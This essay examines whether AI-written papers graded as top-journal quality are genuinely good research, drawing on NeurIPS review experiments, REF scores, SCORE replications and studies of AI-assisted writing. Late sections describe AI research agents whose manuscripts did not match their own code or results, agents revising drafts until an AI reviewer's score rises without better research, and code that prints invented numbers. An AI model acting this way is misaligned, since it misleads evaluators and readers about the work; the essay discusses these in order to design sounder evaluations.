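If graders say that an AI-written paper belongs in a top journal, it is natural to conclude that the paper is good research. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Reviewers can recognize good research.
2. Higher-ranked journals publish better papers on average.
3. Papers in the same tier are of similar quality.
4. What holds for human-written papers also holds for AI-written ones.

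Reviewers recognize quality to some extent, and experts rate papers in higher-ranked journals somewhat higher. But quality varies a great deal within one journal, and AI weakens some of the signs of quality that reviewers rely on.

### Can reviewers recognize good research?

The two NeurIPS committees of 2014 agreed on only about half of the papers they accepted. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* traces much of this to differences of opinion. It models the score that reviewer j gives paper i as

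y_ij = f_i + b_j + ε_ij,

where f_i is the part of the score that all reviewers share, b_j is how generous reviewer j is in general, and ε_ij is that reviewer's own view of the paper. The variance of f was 1.28 and the variance of ε was 1.27. Once the model had removed differences in generosity, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment, then compared the ratings with each paper's citations seven years later. They found 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers online, 427 of them in other venues.

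| Papers | Rating | Correlation with later citations |
|---|---|---|
| 414 accepted | Overall quality | 0.05 |
| 414 accepted | Potential for major impact | 0.16 |
| 414 accepted | Reviewer's confidence | 0.25 |
| 680 rejected | Overall quality | 0.22 |

The quality scores of accepted papers had no significant relationship with citations. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at spotting weak papers but poor at picking out strong ones.

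The figure of 0.05 probably makes reviewers look worse than they are. Nearly all accepted papers have high scores, so there is little variation in scores to compare with citations. Citations are also a poor measure of quality. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, found that psychology and neuroscience papers with at least one serious statistical reporting error averaged 52 citations, compared with 47 for papers without one. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) presents the NeurIPS results more favorably, as evidence that peer review does noticeably better than chance but has a lot of room to improve.

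Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers' confidence is linked to citations because reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, and other researchers find such papers easier to use and cite. If so, reviewers are partly detecting clarity, which matters for AI-written papers because AI models produce clear writing easily.

People's predictions about which findings will replicate are better evidence that they can judge research. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes SCORE, a program in which 865 researchers checked published claims from the social and behavioral sciences. Two teams asked people to predict which findings would hold up in a new study, and by their best measures the predictions were right 76% and 78% of the time. About half of the findings held up, so guessing would have been right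 about half the time. Three automated methods were not consistently effective, but the program began in 2019, so their results are a poor guide to current AI models. Unlike these forecasters, journal referees must judge whether a finding is interesting as well as whether it is true.

### Do higher-ranked journals publish better papers?

The broadest evidence that a journal's rank reflects the quality of its papers comes from the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the United Kingdom's periodic assessment of university research. At least two experts score each article for originality, significance and rigor, with four stars for world-leading work. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *In which fields do higher impact journals publish higher quality articles?*, compared the provisional scores of 96,031 articles with the average citation rates of the journals that published them. The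 correlation was positive in all 27 broad fields, ranging from 0.11 to 0.43. They also summarize an analysis of the previous REF that found a correlation of 0.67 in economics, the highest of any subject.

These correlations are easier to interpret by comparing two randomly chosen articles. If quality and journal rank both followed bell curves, the article from the higher-ranked journal would be better about 54% of the time at a correlation of 0.11, 65% at 0.43, and 74% at 0.67.

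But the experts read published articles, so they could usually see which journal had accepted them. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect the journal's reputation, a possibility that *Judging a book by its cover* (2023) raises. The study found that the correlation depends on the field. In physics, the three journals with the highest impact factors also had the highest estimated chances of a four-star score. (A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations in a given year to the articles it published in the previous two years.) In mathematics there was almost no correlation, partly because most of the journals had similar impact factors of about 1 or 2.

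Technical checks don't depend on a journal's reputation. *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability* (Brembs, 2018) reviewed studies that compared such checks with journal rank. The table includes the results for and against higher-ranked journals. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect.

| Field | Measure | Result for higher-ranked journals |
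|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | Duplicated images | Fewer |
| Medicine | Criteria for evidence-based medicine | Better in two studies, no clear difference in two |
| Biomedicine | Success of replications | Top journals did not stand out |
| Neuroscience | Statistical power | No difference |
| Psychology and cognitive neuroscience | Statistical power | Lower |
| Animal experiments | Reports of blinded assessment | No difference |
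| Animal experiments | Reports of random assignment | Fewer |
| Crystallography | Accuracy of molecular models | Below average in five prominent journals |
| Psychiatric genetics | Size of reported effects | More exaggerated, with smaller samples |
| Genomics | Gene-name errors in spreadsheets | More |
| Psychology and cognitive neuroscience | Incorrect p-values | More |
| Psychology | Signs of p-hacking and similar practices | Worse in the higher-ranked of two journals |

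Brembs concludes that the reliability of research does not rise with journal rank and may even fall. The evidence comes mostly from biomedicine and psychology, and some of the differences may not reflect lower reliability. Gene-name errors, for example, could be more common in prestigious journals because those journals publish longer lists of genes. That kind of explanation doesn't work for crystallography, where the measure already adjusts for the difficulty of the work.

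Brembs sets retractions aside and relies on the other checks, even though retractions look like the most damaging evidence against journal rank. Higher-ranking journals tend to retract a larger share of their papers, and rank accounts for almost 80% of the variation in retractions between journals but only about 20% of the variation in citations. However, journals have retracted only about 0.05% of the literature, and a famous journal has more readers to notice mistakes. Most retracted articles also come from low-ranking journals, because there are so many of those.

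Other studies have found smaller differences, some of which favor prestigious journals. Dougherty and Horne searched 45,144 articles for results that the authors had called significant when their own numbers showed otherwise, or the reverse. They found about four such errors per 100 tests in journals with the lowest impact factors and just under two in those with the highest. This contradicts the table's result for incorrect p-values, which came from only 18 journals. But nearly all of the improvement occurred below an impact factor of 2, so the check can't distinguish a good journal from a famous one.

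Higher-ranked journals did no better on the other two measures. The statistical evidence for a typical significant result was slightly weaker in them. If every effect started with a 50% chance of being real, the evidence would raise that chance to about 90% in the lowest-ranked journals and 87% in the highest-ranked ones. Across 190 replication attempts, findings from higher-ranked journals were successfully replicated less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

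Two studies of narrower topics found almost no link between a journal's rank and the quality of its papers. *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis* scored 1,630 analyses of gene lists for faults in method and reporting, and the correlation between these scores and journal rank was 0.058. *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies* examined 663 first reports of a link between a disease and a possible cause or marker. In most groups of studies, papers in prestigious journals did not exaggerate effects more than papers in other journals. They did in three groups, but impact factor explained only 6% to 11% of the variation.

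Experts thus prefer papers in higher-ranked journals, while technical checks show no consistent advantage for those papers. Both results could be right, because REF scores reward originality and significance, which the technical checks don't measure. Rank is probably a better guide to how interesting a paper is than to whether its results are reliable.

### What the SCORE replications found

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports the SCORE program's attempts to repeat findings from 164 papers that 54 well-known journals published between 2009 and 2018. Most of the replications were large enough to have an excellent chance of detecting an effect of the original size. For 49% of the papers, the replication produced a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.25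 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

The main results compare disciplines, not individual journals. Replication rates ranged from 42.5% for 24 economics papers to 63.1% for 13 education papers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study also can't show whether rank matters, because the team deliberately chose relatively prominent journals. The team notes that papers in less prominent ones might have done better or worse. Still, publication in a well-known journal did not guarantee that a paper's main finding would replicate.

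A failed replication doesn't prove the original claim false, since the new study may have differed in some important way. The replication rate also depends on how success is defined. Across the 13 definitions the team tried, it ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%.

SCORE also shows that reliability is more than one property. In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, economics had the lowest estimated rate of replication with new data, 43%, but nearly the highest rate of reproduction, 70%. Reproduction means getting the same result by running the same analysis on the same data. A third check, robustness, tests whether other reasonable analyses of the same data give a similar answer. The correlations between the three checks ranged from −0.23 to 0.30, so a paper that passes one may well fail another.

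### How much do papers in one journal differ?

A journal's average citation count can be a bad guide to its individual papers. Suppose nine of a journal's ten papers receive two citations each and the tenth receives 82. The average is ten, but no paper received close to that many. In 1992 Seglen showed that real journals follow this pattern, with a few papers receiving a large share of the citations. He concluded that giving every paper in a journal the same value hides the differences that an evaluation should find.

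Waltman and Traag (2017), in *Use of the journal impact factor for assessing individual articles*, accept that citations are uneven within a journal but dispute the conclusion drawn from this. Uneven citations could mean that the papers differ in value, or that the papers have similar value and citations measure it poorly. They imagine two journals with 100 papers each, where 80 of journal A's papers are valuable and 20 of journal B's are. An evaluator who wants to find the 100 valuable papers can choose every paper in journal A, and be right about 80 of them, or choose the 100 most cited papers across both journals.

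Which method is better depends on how accurately citations identify valuable papers. If 90% of valuable papers are highly cited and 90% of the others are not, choosing by citations finds 90 valuable papers and works better than choosing by journal. If both figures are 70%, choosing by citations finds 70, and choosing by journal works better. Waltman and Traag don't claim that either case is closer to reality, and they expect the answer to vary by field and journal.

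This is a good defense of rank against citations, but it doesn't make rank a precise measure. Even in their favorable example, one in five papers in the better journal has little value. In the REF figures for economics, the squared correlation (0.67² ≈ 0.45) suggests that differences in journal rank account for less than half of the variation in experts' scores. In each of the 27 broad fields that Thelwall and colleagues studied, the share was below 20%.

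### What else a top journal rewards

Economists call five journals the "top five": the *American Economic Review*, *Econometrica*, the *Journal of Political Economy*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and the *Review of Economic Studies*. Publishing in one of them can make an economist's career. Across science, the most prestigious journals now accept fewer than 10% of submissions (Brembs 2018, *Corrigendum*), so their editors have to reject sound papers as well as bad ones.

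Topic and fit affect which sound papers a journal accepts. Suppose two economists do equally careful work, one on the minimum wage in the United States and the other on fishing permits in Iceland. The first paper has a better chance at a top-five journal because more of the journal's readers care about the subject. The second might suit a journal of environmental economics. Editors often make such decisions by desk rejection, without sending the paper to reviewers. According to *Replication initiatives will not salvage the trustworthiness of psychology*, a former editor of *Psychological Science* desk-rejected more than 6,000 submissions in five years.

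Novelty also helps a paper get into a high-ranking journal, but novel findings can be less reliable. Dougherty and Horne report that, in a set of 100 psychology studies, the more surprising findings tended to appear in journals with slightly higher impact factors. Surprising findings also replicated less often, though the evidence was inconclusive. *Deep impact* describes a common sequence in which a high-ranking journal publishes a striking first result, and lower-ranked journals later publish weaker results or failed replications.

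Journals also strongly favor positive results and are less interested in replications. The SCORE team extracted every outcome from 200 papers and found that about 90% of the 3,066 claims were statistically significant. In *Are Psychology Journals Anti-replication?*, Martin and Clarke (2017) read the aims and instructions of 1,151 psychology journals and found only 33 that said they accepted replications, though others may accept them without saying so.

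An author's reputation can influence reviewers who know who wrote the paper. *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (2024) summarizes a study of 1,051 articles in 28 economics journals. Journals that showed reviewers the authors' names published more articles that later had little impact, even after the researchers adjusted for article length and journal quality. The journals may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that famous names were the cause.

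An AI-written paper could therefore miss the top five journals because of its topic, or because it reports no effect, even if the research is no worse. An agent that searches for surprising, significant results may also produce papers that look right for a top journal but are less likely to be true.

Reviewers for *PLOS One* and *Scientific Reports* judge whether the methods are sound and the evidence supports the conclusions, and leave readers to decide whether the work is important. Acceptance by either is a narrower achievement than acceptance by a top-five journal, but it is easier to interpret.

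Even so, a policy of reviewing for soundness works only if reviewers catch unsound papers. In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon reported in *Science* that he had sent versions of a fake and obviously flawed cancer study to 304 open-access journals, and that 157 accepted it while 98 rejected it. PLOS One rejected it. Bohannon sent it to no subscription journals, so the test can't show whether they would have done better.

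### Do the same signals work for AI-written papers?

All the evidence so far comes from papers by people, whose writing used to be a fairly good clue to how careful the research was. An invented example shows how much this clue can be worth. Suppose half of all submissions rest on careful research, and that 80% of the careful papers and 30% of the careless ones are well written. The probability that a well-written paper is careful is then

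0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 73%.

If AI then makes 95% of both careful and careless papers well written, the probability that a well-written paper is careful falls to 50%, the same as before anyone reads it. Good writing no longer helps a reviewer find the careful half, even though the research hasn't become worse.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for such a change in preprints from three large archives. They used word patterns in abstracts to detect AI assistance, and measured writing complexity by sentence and word length. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed venue if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal.

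Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated language often disguises weak research. But they measured quality by the verdicts of reviewers and editors, who judged AI-assisted papers less favorably when the writing was more complex. So either reviewers often recognized weak research despite the language, or they disliked prose that sounded like AI. The researchers also couldn't identify AI use with certainty, and their data end in June 2024, when models wrote much worse than they do now.

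*What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) found that papers that were easier to read had a slightly better chance of acceptance between 2017 and 2023, the opposite of what Kusumegi and colleagues found for human writing. Like them, it found a change afterwards, with long sentences linked to much lower acceptance rates in 2024 and 2025. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) examined 69,209 articles on health informatics and concluded that AI assistance is not simply a sign of poorer work. However, these articles had all been published, so the comparison leaves out any weak AI-assisted papers that journals rejected.

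In all three studies, human researchers produced the papers and may have used AI to help write them. When an agent also does the research, more of the usual signs of quality become unreliable. A scientist who invents data risks their career, and co-authors may notice before the paper goes out, but an unsupervised agent is subject to neither check. In ResearchArena, the best agent's manuscripts scored respectably, but many did not match its own code or results.

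A paper's journal tier also depends on where its authors choose to submit it. Waltman and Traag suggest that papers in a journal may be alike partly because researchers send each paper to the most prestigious journal that might take it, and avoid journals that publish much weaker work. Authors often know about weaknesses that the text doesn't reveal, and may submit to a lower-ranked journal because of them. When a grader assigns an AI-written paper to a tier from the manuscript, nobody who knows about any such weaknesses has chosen where to submit it, so the paper may resemble others in the tier without having gone through the same selection.

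### Revising until the reviewer approves

In Dougherty and Horne's version of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. For example, a school that rewards teachers for test scores may get higher scores because teachers drill the test, while the pupils learn no more than before.

Thelwall and colleagues warn that the pursuit of high-impact journals may push human authors to adapt their research to what those journals' reviewers expect. An agent can do the same thing much faster by submitting a draft to an AI reviewer and revising it until the reviewer approves.

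Suppose an agent writes 20 versions of a paper about the same experiments. Differences in wording and the reviewer's inconsistency make the scores vary, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the best of the 20 will score about 0.9 points above the average version. The agent can submit that version and report a large improvement, although the experiments haven't changed.

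A fresh review would remove the part of the gain that came from luck, but not necessarily the part that came from the wording, because AI reviewers tend to share preferences. Baumann and colleagues raised AI reviewers' scores just by having real papers reworded. Some shared preferences could reward worse research habits. *LLM-REVal* found that AI reviewers gave relatively low scores to papers that focused on limitations, so an agent might improve its score by avoiding such topics.

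A revision can improve both the score and the research, as when a reviewer notices a missing comparison and the agent runs it. To distinguish such revisions from ones that only raise the score, testers can give the code and logs of the first and last versions to experts who took no part in the revisions. If the AI reviewer's scores rise but the experts' scores do not, the agent has probably learned to raise the AI reviewer's scores without improving the research.

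### The case for tiers, and the alternatives

Journal tiers remain useful despite these problems. Researchers know the journals in their field, so "about as good as a typical paper in this journal" means more to them than a score of 6.2 out of 10. Assigning a tier also requires an overall judgment. A grader who praises the writing, the method and the literature review must still decide whether the paper as a whole is worth publishing.

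A journal's tier is also known as soon as a paper is published, whereas citations take years to accumulate. Waltman and Traag cite some researchers who argue that, for very recent papers, the journal's impact factor may predict later influence better than the paper's own citations do.

Averages can be informative even when individual ratings are not. Suppose graders' errors have a standard deviation of one tier. A single paper's rating is then nearly useless, but if graders rate 100 papers from each of two versions of an agent, the standard error of the difference between the averages is only about √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.14 tiers. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that graders share. If they prefer the newer version's writing style, its average can be higher even if its research is no better, and rating more papers won't correct this.

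Several other measures could replace tiers or supplement them.

| Measure | What it can show | When it is available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal tier | Overall standing among published papers | At once | Mixes soundness with topic, novelty and prestige |
| Separate ratings for soundness and importance | Where a paper is strong or weak | At once | Graders may agree even less on each part |
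| Rerunning the original analysis | Whether the data and code give the reported result | Often within days | Repeats any flaw in the design |
| Replication with new data | Whether the finding holds up | Months or years | Expensive, and sometimes impossible |
| Later use | Whether other people found the work useful | Years | Also reflects fashion and fame |

Cortes and Lawrence recommend separate scores for clarity, rigor, significance and originality, which organizers would combine using an agreed formula. At present, each reviewer decides privately how much weight to give each quality. The Unjournal's evaluators already rate several criteria separately, alongside their two tier scales. But separate scores may not be more reliable. In the 2014 experiment, the two committees' overall scores correlated at 0.55, while their ratings of potential impact correlated at only 0.27. The difference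 may be partly because reviewers could rate impact only as high or low.

Rerunning the analysis may be easier for AI-written papers than for human ones. The SCORE researchers could obtain the data for only 24% of 600 published papers. At least approximately the same result came out 91% of the time when authors had shared both data and code, but only 38% of the time when the researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Testers can avoid most of this difficulty by requiring an agent to save everything it uses. They still have to read the code, because rerunning a program that prints an invented number won't reveal that the number was invented.

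Replication with new data is a harder test and takes a lot of work. In SCORE, teams began replications of 198 papers and finished 164. A successful replication can also repeat the original study's mistake, for instance if both studies use the same faulty questionnaire.

Later use is the measure here that comes closest to importance, but AI may be changing it too. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who started using AI cited more books, and cited newer and less famous papers, than similar researchers who did not. That may be good for science, but it makes citation counts from different years harder to compare. Agents that write thousands of papers could distort the counts much more, because they could cite one another's papers even if no person had read or used them.
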